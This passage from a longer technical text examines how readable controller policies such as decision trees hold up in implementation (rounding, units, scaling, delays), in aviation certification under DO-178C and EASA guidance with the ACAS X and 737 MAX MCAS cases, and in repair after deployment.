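The trees performed well in the simulations, which covered one January. Compared with the building's default controller, they saved 150 kWh in Pittsburgh and 72 kWh in Tucson. The better of the earlier methods saved 130 kWh and 33 kWh. An and colleagues report a 68% increase in savings, but this figure averages a small percentage increase in Pittsburgh and a very large one in Tucson, and the total saving across both cities rose by 37%.

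### Rounding near a threshold

A small error in a number can change a tree's action completely if the number is close to a threshold. In the Hangzhou program, suppose the incoming lane has 5 waiting vehicles and 8 within 150 metres. The priority is 13 if the outgoing lane has 12 vehicles and 0 if it has 13, so miscounting one car can change which lights turn green.

The heating tree's threshold, 20.625, happens to avoid the most common rounding problem. Computers store numbers in binary, which can represent 20.625 exactly because it is a whole number of eighths. Binary can't represent 20.6 exactly, and the nearest 32-bit number is about 20.6000004, while the nearest 64-bit number is much closer to 20.6. Suppose the threshold were 20.6 and a C program stored a reading of 20.6 in 32 bits. If the threshold were written simply as 20.6, C would store it in 64 bits, and on most computers the reading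 would count as above it. The heater would then switch off when the printed tree would keep it on.

Some chips avoid such numbers by storing temperatures as whole tenths of a degree, so the threshold has to become 20.6 or 20.7. Choosing 20.6 keeps the action the same for every reading in tenths, but choosing 20.7 gives the wrong action for a reading of 20.7.

To find these errors, engineers can test the compiled program at every threshold and at the nearest values the device can store on either side, then compare its actions with those of the checked policy. If the tree came from a table, they can also run every row through the device, which is quick for the 26,244 rows of the heating table. If a rounding error can't be removed, the closed-loop proof has to allow for it, just as it allows for an inaccurate thermometer.

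### Units and scaling

Errors in units are larger and often easier to notice. If the sensors report Fahrenheit, the program reads a room at 20 degrees Celsius as 68, and the tree never switches the heaters on. Swapped sensors are harder to spot because the readings all look reasonable. A programmer who forgets that C counts from 0 might connect the sensor in room 5 to x[5], and the tree would then use the temperature of a different room. Comparing the program with the table wouldn't reveal either mistake, because that test bypasses the sensors. Engineers have to warm one sensor at a time, check which number changes inside the program, and compare that number with a reference thermometer.

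The same thing can happen with actions. Some relays switch a heater on when they receive 0 instead of 1. With such a relay, the heating tree would heat warm rooms and leave cold ones unheated, even though its code was correct.

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, studied this kind of error for vision-language-action policies, neural networks that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Such a network often gives each part of a movement as a number z on a standard scale, and separate data convert it into a physical movement:

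action = q01 + z × (q99 − q01)

Here q01 and q99 are a low and a high value taken from the movements in the training data. If they are −0.5 and 0.5, a network output of 0.8 becomes a movement of 0.3. With values of −0.2 and 0.6 from another dataset, the same output becomes 0.44, so the robot moves almost 50% further even though the network hasn't changed.

To isolate this effect, Tai replayed recorded demonstrations of a simulated robot arm instead of running a network. The demonstrations came from LIBERO, a standard set of tasks. He converted the movements to the standard scale with the correct scaling data, then converted them back with data from related datasets that someone could plausibly select by mistake, and replayed them from the same starting positions. He counted only demonstrations that succeeded when he used the correct data for both steps.

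| Task set | Successes with the correct scaling | Successes with each wrong scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28 of 28 | 8, 5, 2 |
| Spatial | 26 of 26 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Object | 28 of 28 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Long | 23 of 23 | 1, 0, 0 |

Partly incorrect scaling also caused failures. Only 17 of the 28 demonstrations succeeded when the scaling was a quarter of the way from the correct data to the most harmful data for the Goal tasks, and only 7 succeeded when it was halfway. The gripper commands were the same throughout, so they can't explain the failures.

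During replay, the arm had no way to detect that it was off course, whereas a network with a camera might correct some of the error. The experiment therefore shows that wrong scaling alone can ruin a task, but it doesn't show how often real robots would fail.

Engineers can detect the mistake before the robot moves by converting the same outputs with both sets of data and comparing the results. The size of the difference is only a rough guide to the danger. On the Goal tasks, the wrong scaling with the smallest average difference left 5 successes, while one with a slightly larger difference left 8. Blocking any unexplained difference therefore seems safer than accepting small ones.

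### Delays and compilers

A correct program can still choose the wrong action if its readings are out of date. The room in the last section stayed between 19 and 21 degrees because its controller checked the temperature every minute and switched the heater on at 20 or below. Suppose each reading arrives a minute late. The room is at 19.5 degrees and the heater is on, so a minute later it is at 20.5. The controller now receives the old reading of 19.5 and leaves the heater on, and the room reaches 21.5. A delay like this can make a machine overshoot or swing back and forth. Engineers can measure the delay by recording when the sensor takes each reading and when the action takes effect, with the computer under its maximum load. The closed-loop proof then has to include the longest delay.

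The compiler, which turns the C code into instructions for the chip, can also change decisions. It has little to rearrange in a simple test, but if a test adds up several weighted variables, the compiler may add them in a different order, which can change the last digits of the sum and flip a decision near the threshold.

Some broken sensors send NaN ("not a number"), which can expose another difference. In C, any "at most" or "greater than" comparison with NaN is false, so the heating tree follows "else" at both tests and switches both heaters off. If a programmer replaced "at most 20.625" with "greater than 20.625" and swapped the branches, the program would behave the same for every real temperature, but NaN would switch both heaters on. Some compiler settings that speed up programs assume that NaN never occurs, so the compiler may make this swap itself.

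Formulas can also depend on rules that C doesn't follow. In Liao and colleagues' traffic formulas, dividing by 0 gives 1. Ordinary C division doesn't do this, so a direct translation can choose a different phase when a lane is empty. Engineers can catch these problems by testing the exact program that will go on the machine, including with zeros and NaN, and by repeating the tests whenever they change the compiler or its settings.

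Tai recommends treating everything that affects the physical action as part of the policy, and recording it along with the weights. His list includes the scaling data, the meaning of the gripper commands, how often the controller acts, and how long it holds each action. For the heating tree, the record would cover the compiled program and compiler settings, which sensor supplies each x, its units, the acceptable delay, and whether an output of 1 switches the heater on.

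## Certifying a controller

A certification authority bases its decision on evidence from the earlier tasks: what reviewers found when they read the policy, what the closed-loop proof covers, and how the program behaved on the real device. The fifth premise of the argument for inspectable policies was that the readable policy can itself be part of this evidence. Aviation is a good test of this premise because its assessors already follow detailed rules for ordinary software and regulators are drafting rules for learned components. A small tree fits the existing rules well, unlike a neural network. But the US authority has approved a collision-avoidance system whose logic is a huge table, and it also certified an airliner with a short, readable control rule that contributed to two fatal crashes.

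### What assessors ask of ordinary software

Aircraft makers usually show that their software is acceptable by following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same standard as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it.

The amount of certification work depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Engineers first assess the hazards of the function the software serves, then use that assessment to assign the software a level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. The standard sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

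For the code itself, the main steps are:

1. Engineers turn what the aircraft needs into software requirements, and refine them until a programmer can write code from them directly.
2. They link every piece of code to the requirement it implements, and every requirement to its code.
3. They write tests from the requirements, including tests at the boundaries between cases and tests with invalid inputs.
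4. They measure which parts of the code these tests exercised. This is called structural coverage.

The last step helps catch code that no requirement calls for. If the tests never reach a line, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, when a decision combines several comparisons, such as "flaps up and speed below 200", the tests must also show that each comparison can change the outcome on its own.

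### Four test runs for the heating tree

The ten-room heating tree isn't aircraft software, but it is small enough to take through all four steps. Its C code needs only two requirements:

- R1: The first heater is on if room 2 is at most 20.625 degrees, and off otherwise.
- R2: The second heater is on if room 5 is at most 20.625 degrees, and off otherwise.

Four test runs, one for each leaf, follow from these:

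| Room 2 | Room 5 | First heater (R1) | Second heater (R2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | on | on |
| 20 | 21 | on | off |
| 21 | 20 | off | on |
| 21 | 21 | off | off |

Each leaf sets two outputs, and an assessor can trace one to R1 and the other to R2 in a few seconds. The four runs reach all four leaves, so each of the three predicates is true in at least one run and false in at least one other. Because every predicate is a single comparison, these runs also meet the stricter rule for level A. Fewer runs wouldn't be enough, since each reaches only one leaf.

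Full coverage doesn't mean the code is right. If a programmer typed 20.25 instead of 20.625, all four runs would still pass. The boundary tests in step 3 would catch the mistake, because they use 20.625 and the next reading above it.

Coverage also depends on how the programmer arranges the code. The tree could be rewritten as two separate "if" statements, one for each heater. Two runs would then cover every branch, one with both rooms cold and one with both warm. These runs would pass even if the programmer had swapped the temperatures of rooms 2 and 5, but the second and third runs in the table would fail.

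A reader also can't tell from R1 and R2 why two thermostats keep ten rooms within their range. In DO-178C, a requirement that adds something beyond the requirements above it, such as the threshold of 20.625, is a "derived" requirement, and safety engineers have to review it. The argument that the threshold works comes from the synthesis algorithm or from a closed-loop proof. DO-333, a supplement to the standard, lets engineers use formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests.

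A larger tree becomes hard to trace to requirements before it becomes hard to test. The exact tree for the same building has 8,649 leaves, and a computer could easily test each one. But writing 8,649 requirements would only copy the tree into another document, and no assessor could judge whether each one made sense. The 11-node cruise-control tree is much easier to trace. Its main predicates come from the worst-case braking calculation, so an assessor can compare the leaves with a single rule.

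The assessor must also decide whether to trust the tool that wrote the code. If engineers rely on a tool's output without checking it, aviation standards require them to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) takes the same approach to AI-based tools and says that they may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. This approach suits dtControl, because a separate program can check its output by comparing the finished tree with the original table.

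### Coverage of a network and of a table

An assessor learns almost nothing from the structural coverage of a neural network. The program that runs the network is a short loop, and the same few lines of code can serve all 300 ReLU units in one of the ACAS Xu networks. Those lines branch on whether a unit's sum is positive. A single input normally makes some sums positive and others not, so it takes the branch both ways, and a handful of inputs can cover nearly all the code. If somebody replaced every weight with a random number, the same inputs would probably still cover it, although the network's advice would be nonsense.

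Tracing fails too, since no particular weight implements a requirement such as "turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead". In slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) contrasts conventional software with machine learning. People design conventional software for other people to understand, and its source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, people can't directly understand the model's design, and its details don't trace directly to what the function needs.

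The code of a lookup table is equally uninformative, because a few inputs can exercise the whole search routine, so engineers have to check the data. Each row in a table has a meaning of its own, unlike a weight. DO-178C has objectives for data stored separately from the code, and engineers must verify that these data are correct and complete. A program can go through all 26,244 rows of the heating table, but it needs a rule for deciding whether a row is correct, and that rule often has to come from an analysis of the closed loop.

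Full branch coverage gives an assessor stronger evidence when the policy is a small, readable tree. The tree's code has the same structure as the policy, so tests that exercise every branch also exercise every kind of decision. In a network or a table, the decisions are stored in the numbers, so tests can cover all of the code and still miss some kinds of decision.

### What regulators propose for learned components

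Regulators have responded to this problem far more by asking for different evidence than by asking for readable models. EASA calls this evidence "learning assurance" in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Developers have to show that their data are correct and represent the conditions in which the system will operate, that the trained model performs well on inputs it hasn't seen, and that it stays reliable when conditions vary. They must still meet the requirements for the whole system and provide ordinary assurance for the software that runs the model.

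EASA also limits where developers may use such models. At first it will exclude supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, from components at levels A and B. For unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, the limit is level D. A learned component whose failure could be catastrophic would therefore not qualify, even with all this evidence.

The concept paper is an early guide to what EASA may expect, and EASA states that it isn't definitive guidance. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for formal rules on AI trustworthiness. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them under supervision, and a second, due in 2026, would apply the framework to particular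 areas of aviation.

A proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026) adds reinforcement learning, which produced many of the policies in the earlier sections. It also adds symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation, in which people may be remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026.

The industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on it together since 2019. The first issue covers only supervised learning where training ends before deployment, and only up to level C for aircraft software. They had aimed to publish it in June 2026 and were working through about 1,800 comments in the summer of 2025. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would need is due by the end of June 2027.

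The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan, so it sets no requirements for applicants. It distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses.

An inspectable policy might let an engineer avoid much of this. If a tree comes from controller synthesis and every leaf traces to a requirement, the engineer can argue that it is conventional software and certify it under DO-178C, with no automatic limit at level C. This could be the largest benefit of readability in certification. EASA reports that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods.

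The argument is weaker for a tree that VIPER extracts from a neural network. The tree is itself a machine-learning model, and an assessor could reasonably ask about the network, the simulator and the states missing from the training examples. The engineer might answer that none of this matters once they have verified the finished tree against its requirements and proved the closed loop safe. That seems right in principle, since people also write code for reasons that nobody records. But an authority may not accept this answer, so an applicant would be wise to ask before starting.

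### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes two audiences for this information.

Developers, certification authorities, maintenance engineers and accident investigators need detailed explanations. EASA wants these to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias that remains after training, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. An explanation can cover the whole model or a single output. Developers may choose the method, and EASA's examples include saliency maps, the kind of importance map that Kohler and colleagues criticised.

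Pilots, air traffic controllers and other operators need shorter explanations that help them with the task at hand. In an emergency, a long explanation can do harm because it takes time to read. EASA suggests that an operator's explanation might include the goal of an action, the circumstances the system considered and any trade-off it made. A path through a decision tree provides only part of this. "Heater off because room 2 is above 20.625 degrees" gives the condition but not the goal, which is to keep all ten rooms comfortable.

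How much explanation an operator needs also depends on the system's authority. EASA requires no operator explanations for a fully autonomous system, which has no operator, but it expects engineers and investigators to need explanations at every level of automation. An inspectable policy for such a system therefore has to be justified by what engineers and investigators need.

EASA asks applicants to record enough data for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs around an incident. With a decision tree, an investigator can use this record to trace a bad action to one path, whereas with a neural network they can only reproduce the action and then look for its cause. Both analyses need recorded inputs, and neither shows whether a recorded value was correct.

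None of EASA's explainability objectives in Issue 2 requires an inspectable policy. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA also leaves the form of explanation open and asks for a level of explanation that fits "the safety and operational context". EASA puts learning assurance first because it considers explanations impractical without confidence that the model performs as intended. A readable decision tree trained on the wrong data would fail learning assurance.

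Kinská and colleagues suggest that explainability "may even become a legal requirement", and the EU's AI Act gives this some support. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately, but it doesn't prescribe the form of the policy. In aviation, the Act applies through the sector's own rules, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response.

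### How ACAS X gained approval without readable logic

ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system from the section on proofs, shows that authorities can approve a policy that nobody can read as a whole. In 2018, RTCA and EUROCAE published standards for ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft. The FAA then issued TSO-C219, a technical standard order under which manufacturers can get approval for equipment that meets the standard. The approved logic uses the original kind of table, not the neural networks that Bak and Tran tested.

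The table replaced the more readable rules of an older system, TCAS II. Engineers wrote those rules by hand, and over the years the rules had grown into a complicated set of special cases. The designers of ACAS X instead wrote down a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a list of penalties, with a large penalty for a near collision and smaller ones for an unnecessary alert or a reversal of earlier advice. An algorithm then computed the table that minimises the expected penalty.

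An assessor can read and challenge the model and the costs, even though the table computed from them is far too large to read. If pilots complain about too many alerts, for example, engineers can raise the cost of an alert and compute a new table. In this case, people inspect the problem that the algorithm solved and use other evidence to check the solution.

Much of that evidence came from simulation. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the system for the FAA, used radar recordings to model how aircraft meet, then simulated very large numbers of encounters. A common measure is the risk ratio, the number of near collisions with the system divided by the number without it. If 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision without the system and 100 do with it, the risk ratio is 0.1. The developers also counted unnecessary alerts, and the FAA tested prototypes in flight.

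Simulations of this kind estimate how often something goes wrong, and they can miss rare failures, as the cart-pole experiments showed. If a million independent encounters of one type produce no near collision, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about three in a million. The estimate also assumes that the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

Jeannin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), proved a formula that describes when a piece of advice is safe under stated assumptions. They then compared it with the table in a version of the system still under development, and found cases where the two conflicted. The formula provides the rule needed to check a table's rows. This is also a use of readability, but people could read the formula for safe advice, while the policy remained a table.

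Finally, each manufacturer has to show that its equipment implements the standard logic correctly. This is comparatively easy, because the standard describes the algorithms in detail and engineers can compare the equipment's output with reference results.

ACAS X is strong evidence that authorities can approve a system they cannot read, but weaker evidence that readability is unnecessary in general. A national laboratory and several authorities spent about a decade on one system that thousands of aircraft can share, and a company with a single controller may not be able to afford a similar effort. ACAS Xa is also a backup. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart well before it issues any advice, and a pilot generally carries out that advice. A controller that flies the aircraft continuously on its own would need stronger evidence.

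### The readable rule in the 737 MAX

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) shows the opposite problem. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX to adjust how the aircraft handles at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In simplified form, its rule is:

```
flaps up?
 |-- no:  do nothing
 |-- yes: autopilot off?
           |-- no:  do nothing
           |-- yes: measured angle of attack above threshold?
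                     |-- no:  do nothing
                     |-- yes: move the stabiliser to push the nose down
```

This tree has three predicates and four leaves, like the heating tree. Anyone can follow it, and four test runs would cover it. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. One operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

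In its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, which used only that sensor during the flight, followed its rule correctly and pushed the nose down. When the pilots raised it with the trim switches, MCAS paused for five seconds and then responded to the same false reading. This happened more than 20 times before the crash.

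Reading the rule would not have revealed that the sensor was wrong. It could have led someone to ask what would happen if the measured angle was wrong, but answering that requires knowledge of the sensors, the stabiliser and the pilots, none of which appear in the tree.

Boeing did consider unintended activation in its hazard assessment, but the official reports find much of the failure in that assessment. In a September 2019 report on the assumptions behind it, the US National Transportation Safety Board explains that Boeing had classified the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not reproduce the sensor failure that could cause the movement. In the real flights, the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set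 off several other warnings, which distracted the pilots.

The Indonesian investigators concluded that these assumptions made reliance on a single sensor seem acceptable. Under Boeing's assessment, the design met the certification requirements. The hazard assessment determines how much evidence the software needs and whether a second sensor is necessary, so a mistake in it affects everything after it, and even perfect requirements tracing and full coverage can't correct that mistake.

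The size of the action also matters. Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The rule looks the same in both versions because its conditions don't show how dangerous the action in the last leaf is.

Supporters of inspectable policies can fairly object that a rule is useful only to people who can see it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Different groups received information about it in fragments, and the pilots' manuals didn't explain it. If every assessor had seen the rule on one page, with its single sensor, the new limit of 2.5 degrees and the repeated activation, somebody might have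 stopped it, but that page would have needed to describe much more than the policy.

The later redesign of MCAS supports the same diagnosis, because each change deals with false readings or their effects and none makes the rule easier to read. The updated system compares both sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree too much. It activates only once for each event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

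### Where readability helps an assessor

A small inspectable policy helps most with the software objectives that cover the steps between requirements and finished code. Engineers can write requirements that match its branches, trace each action to its requirement and back, and look for branches that no requirement calls for. Structural coverage then provides some evidence about the policy's decisions as well as its code. These benefits depend on the size of the tree and on whether engineers can understand its predicates.

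A readable tree can also help assessors investigate unintended behaviour, if they use it to find odd cases and send those to the safety engineers. For example, a leaf that responds to one sensor with a powerful action should prompt a check of what happens when that sensor fails. People did poorly at finding faults in the earlier experiments, so an authority should treat this as an extra check and should not accept less testing because of it.

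The readable form can't establish how serious a hazard is, how many sensors the function needs, or how quickly a pilot will react. It also doesn't replace tests on the real equipment, control over which version goes into the aircraft, or evidence about the training data if the policy was learned. An unreadable policy can meet its objectives with other evidence, as ACAS X did, although this may cost more.

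Nobody seems to have measured that cost difference. To test it directly, someone could prepare two certification cases for the same controller, one as a tree and one as a network, plant the same faults in both, and give each to different assessors. Until then, the claim that readable policies are easier to certify rests on how well small trees fit DO-178C. That argument is good for software that engineers can treat as conventional, but weaker for learned components, because regulators are writing rules for them that don't depend on reading the policy.

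## Patching a controller after deployment

Certification covers the version of a controller that the authority examined. Once that version is in service, someone will eventually report a failure, and an engineer will have to fix it without breaking the rest of a policy that works almost everywhere. The sixth premise of the argument for inspectable policies was that engineers can trace such a fault to one part of the policy and patch it without causing regressions. A readable policy makes faults easier to trace but helps less with preventing regressions, and some repair methods for neural networks now come with guarantees of their own.

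The work usually goes in this order:

1. Reproduce the failure from recorded data.
2. Find the decision that caused it and the part of the policy behind that decision.
3. Choose the smallest change that corrects it.
4. Check for regressions.
5. Repeat the closed-loop proof.
6. Get approval for the change.
7. Release the new version and watch it.

### From a failure to a faulty decision

Reproducing a failure is about equally hard for every form of policy. The action depends only on the present state, so an engineer can enter the recorded state into a copy of the tree, table or network and should get the recorded action. If the copy gives a different action, the fault is probably in the compiled program or the scaling data, and editing the policy would be a mistake. The log therefore needs to include the readings as the controller received them and the exact program version.

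The error that causes a failure often comes before the last action. If a car crashes despite braking as hard as it can, for example, the error came earlier. With a model of the system, an engineer can work backwards through the run and check at each step whether another action would still have prevented the failure. When the heater's threshold was mistyped as 20.5 degrees, the room went from 19.2 degrees to 20.2 and then above its limit of 21. Switching the heater off at 20.2 would have taken the room back to 19.2, so the decision to correct is the one that left the heater on at 20.2.

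This search uses only the model and the recorded run. The form of the policy matters when the engineer asks which other states share the fault. With a tree, they can read from the path that the heater is on at every temperature up to 20.5. With a table, they have one faulty row and must search for others like it. With a network, they have one faulty state and need a verifier, or a lot of sampling, to find how far the fault extends.

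### Small edits by hand

Bastani and colleagues repaired their simplified Pong game by hand. They examined the solver's counterexample, in which the paddle may miss the ball, and found a region of states in which the tree chose a clearly poor action. Their patch was one new test at the top:

```
state in the faulty region?
 |-- yes: safer action
 |-- no:  (the old tree, unchanged)
```

They then ran the solver again, and it proved in just under five seconds that the controller never loses.

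The proof also succeeded when they left the tree alone and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9, on a screen 30 units wide. In real machines, a stronger brake or a better sensor may likewise remove a failure that looked like a fault in the policy, and engineers can make this kind of repair whatever form the policy takes.

Kohler and colleagues edited tree programs for two Atari games. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives points for shooting enemies and none for collecting a diver. The trained policy therefore collected divers but usually failed to bring them to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the start of the program that sends the submarine up when a diver's position is above 0. This raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%, though that percentage measures only the behaviour the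 line was meant to produce.

In the full version of Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the height of the ball. The two heights are 99.9% correlated in the normal game, so the program scored well. In a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, policies that rely on the opponent do badly. Kohler and colleagues replaced that variable, and the program then played well in both versions. Earlier researchers had fixed the same fault by hiding the opponent and training a new network.

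The Pong edit is a better argument for readable policies than the Seaquest line or Bastani and colleagues' top-level test. It replaced one variable in one test, which requires a policy that has separate tests. The other two changes could also be put in front of a neural network, which would decide whenever they didn't apply. In both Atari games, though, the researchers knew what was wrong before they edited the policy, and they checked the results by playing the games, without a proof.

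Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate several kinds of policy, and the researchers' programs received the highest ratings. The participants did not have to repair a policy, so we still don't know how often a typical engineer would choose the right edit.

### What a local change leaves alone

In a deterministic system, engineers can identify exactly which runs a patch can affect. Let R be the set of states in which the patch changes the controller's action. The old and new controllers behave identically until a run enters R, so a run that never enters R is unchanged. Engineers can therefore concentrate regression tests on the runs that enter R.

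A new test at the top of a tree defines R directly. If the engineer moves a threshold, R contains the states that reach that test and fall between the old and new values. For the heater, these are the temperatures above 20 and up to 20.5. In a table, R is the list of changed rows. Adjusting the weights of a neural network can scatter R over the whole range of inputs, and locating R can be as hard as verifying the network.

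The length of an edit does not reliably indicate the size of R. Changing one number in the first test of a large tree can redirect thousands of states, while adding a new branch near the bottom may affect only a few. In a diagram with shared branches, a change to one node affects every path that leads to it.

Even if R is small, a patch to it can still cause problems outside it. After passing through R, the system may enter states that the old controller never reached, where the unchanged parts of the policy may perform badly. This is a particular danger with the very small trees from dtControl 2+ε, which have no guarantee in states that the original policy can't reach.

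Engineers also have to fix a fault in the document where it arose. If a tool generates the tree from a table, and the table from a model, the next run overwrites any edit to the tree. Correcting the model can change the table and completely rearrange the tree, so the engineer should compare the old and new tables row by row to find R.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLink-Agent*, built a maintenance system around regression checks. It looks after controllers that choose the quality of streamed video over Starlink satellite connections, where too high a quality makes playback stall. A language model proposes each patch, but it can only fill in a fixed form, for example by selecting a more cautious setting under certain network conditions. The system then replays recorded connections with the old and new controllers. It accepts a patch to a rule-based controller only if the patch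 meets limits of this kind:

- At most 1% of sessions on the problem connections stall for more than 10 seconds in total.
- The quality score there falls by at most 8%.
- On a set of 192 connections that previously worked well, the quality score falls by at most 2%, and the share of badly stalled sessions rises by at most half a percentage point.

For the rule-based controller RobustMPC, the accepted patches cut badly stalled sessions from 45 to 7 in the replays without lowering quality on the connections that had worked well. Using one cautious setting everywhere left only 4 badly stalled sessions but did lower quality on those connections. The regression check made a larger difference with another controller, BOLA. A patch chosen only for the problem connections would have lowered quality on the good ones by 8%. The accepted patch did not measurably lower it, although it prevented fewer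 stalls.

Xie and colleagues also tested having the system replay only a few connections. One candidate patch passed this quick check for all four groups of connections but failed the full replay for two of them, because 2.6% of sessions still stalled badly.

The same procedure worked for three neural controllers. Each patch was a separate rule that lowered the requested quality when the network's choice looked risky, so nobody had to read or retrain the network. On average, the share of badly stalled sessions fell from 39% to just under 10%. Bounded patches and regression tests can therefore work without an inspectable policy. However, an accepted patch has passed only on the recorded connections, which doesn't prove that it will work on others.

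### A readable edit that breaks the proof

Suppose a tenant complains that the original heater, with its threshold at 20 degrees, sometimes lets the room drop almost to 19. An engineer raises the threshold to 20.5 so that the heater comes on sooner. Changing this one number in a one-line rule fixes the complaint, because the room soon stays above 19.5.

The edit also breaks the specification. The old controller cooled the room from any temperature between 20 and 20.5, but the new one warms it past 21. This isn't obvious from the edited line, but an engineer who repeats the set calculation finds it immediately.

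The repeated proof can be much shorter than the original. The controller still takes the same actions outside R, so the old proof remains valid there. The engineer only has to check R, where the check fails. This shortcut works for any policy if R is known and the old proof used an invariant. A proof that covers only a fixed number of steps takes more work, because the engineer has to follow the new runs after they leave R.

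Half of all starting temperatures between 19 and 21 lead to a violation, so a handful of random tests would almost certainly have caught this fault too. The cart-pole tree that failed from only 12 of 100 million starting states is a better example of when an engineer needs a proof.

The calculation also shows why the tenant's complaint needs a different repair. With a threshold of θ, the room ends up between θ − 1 and θ + 1 degrees, a 2-degree band that fits between 19 and 21 only if θ is exactly 20. If the controller instead reads the temperature every 30 seconds, the room changes by only half a degree between readings, and the band shrinks to 1 degree. A threshold of 20.5 then keeps the room between 20 and 21 once it has warmed up. As with the longer paddle, the repair that works depends on something that isn't in the rule a person would read, in this case how often the controller reads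 the temperature.

### Letting an algorithm repair the tree

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues named automatic repair of trees as a direction for future research. König and colleagues attempt it with VESPA, whose verifier reports the states from which it could not prove a tree safe. Their repair loop works as follows:

1. Run the verifier. If it proves the tree safe, stop.
2. Otherwise, trace each violation back in time, by 10 steps for cart-pole and by up to 200 for the car in the valley, to a region where the controller may still be able to avoid it.
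3. Train the tree further by reinforcement learning, with half of the practice runs starting in those regions and the rest starting normally.
4. Verify the new tree, and keep it only if the result is good enough compared with the current one.

For the car in the valley, "safe" means certain to reach the goal within 200 steps. None of the 12 original trees met this specification. On average, the verifier could prove it for 56% of the starting regions. König and colleagues ran the loop five times on each tree, with up to five rounds of training per run, and 53 of the 60 runs ended with a complete proof. Average reward rose from 84 to 92.

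To find out how much the counterexamples contributed, they also ran the loop with all practice runs starting normally. This version still produced a proof in 46 of the 60 runs, so most of the success came from training further and checking each result. Both versions succeeded in 42 cases, only the version with counterexamples in 11, and only the version without them in 4. A sign test on the 15 cases where the versions differed gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the difference in the number of proofs could be chance. There is better evidence that counterexamples save time, at least on cart-pole, where the loop reached an average guarantee of about 85 steps in two rounds with them and ten without.

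On cart-pole, the repair also caused a regression. The average guarantee rose from 64 steps to at least 93, but the average reward fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The median reward hardly changed (492 after the repair), so a minority of the trees must have become much worse. König and colleagues suggest that the reward fell because the practice runs ended at step 200, while the reward counts 500 steps. Their loop accepted any cart-pole tree that the verifier could guarantee for at least as many steps as before, even if its reward fell. A limit on lost reward, like the limits on lost quality in SafeLink-Agent, would have rejected the worst of these trees.

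Repairing a tree this way also loses much of the benefit of a local edit, because further training can change tests anywhere in the tree. R may therefore be large, and someone has to reread the whole tree.

### Repairing a neural network

The usual way to correct a network is fine-tuning, or training it further on the inputs it got wrong. This can damage decisions that were right before. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why a more careful edit is difficult. Each weight in a ReLU network influences both which units are active for a given input and what output the active units produce, so changing a weight can move the boundaries between input regions as well as change the outputs within them.

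One repair method uses two copies of the network. The first stays unchanged and determines which units are active. The second computes the output, and the repair changes only one of its layers. The output then changes linearly with that layer's weights, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the smallest change that corrects every listed input, or prove that no change to that layer can correct them all. To repair a whole region of inputs, the algorithm divides it into pieces on which the network is linear and corrects the corners of each piece.

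Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their repair method on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which gave forbidden advice in some situations. The repair took 21 seconds and guarantees correct advice everywhere on ten flat slices through the five-dimensional range of inputs. They also tested the repaired network on inputs outside those slices. It was right on all 5,466 test inputs that the original network had got right, whereas fine-tuning made 650 of them wrong. The repair also corrected 5,176 of another 5,466 inputs that the original had got wrong.

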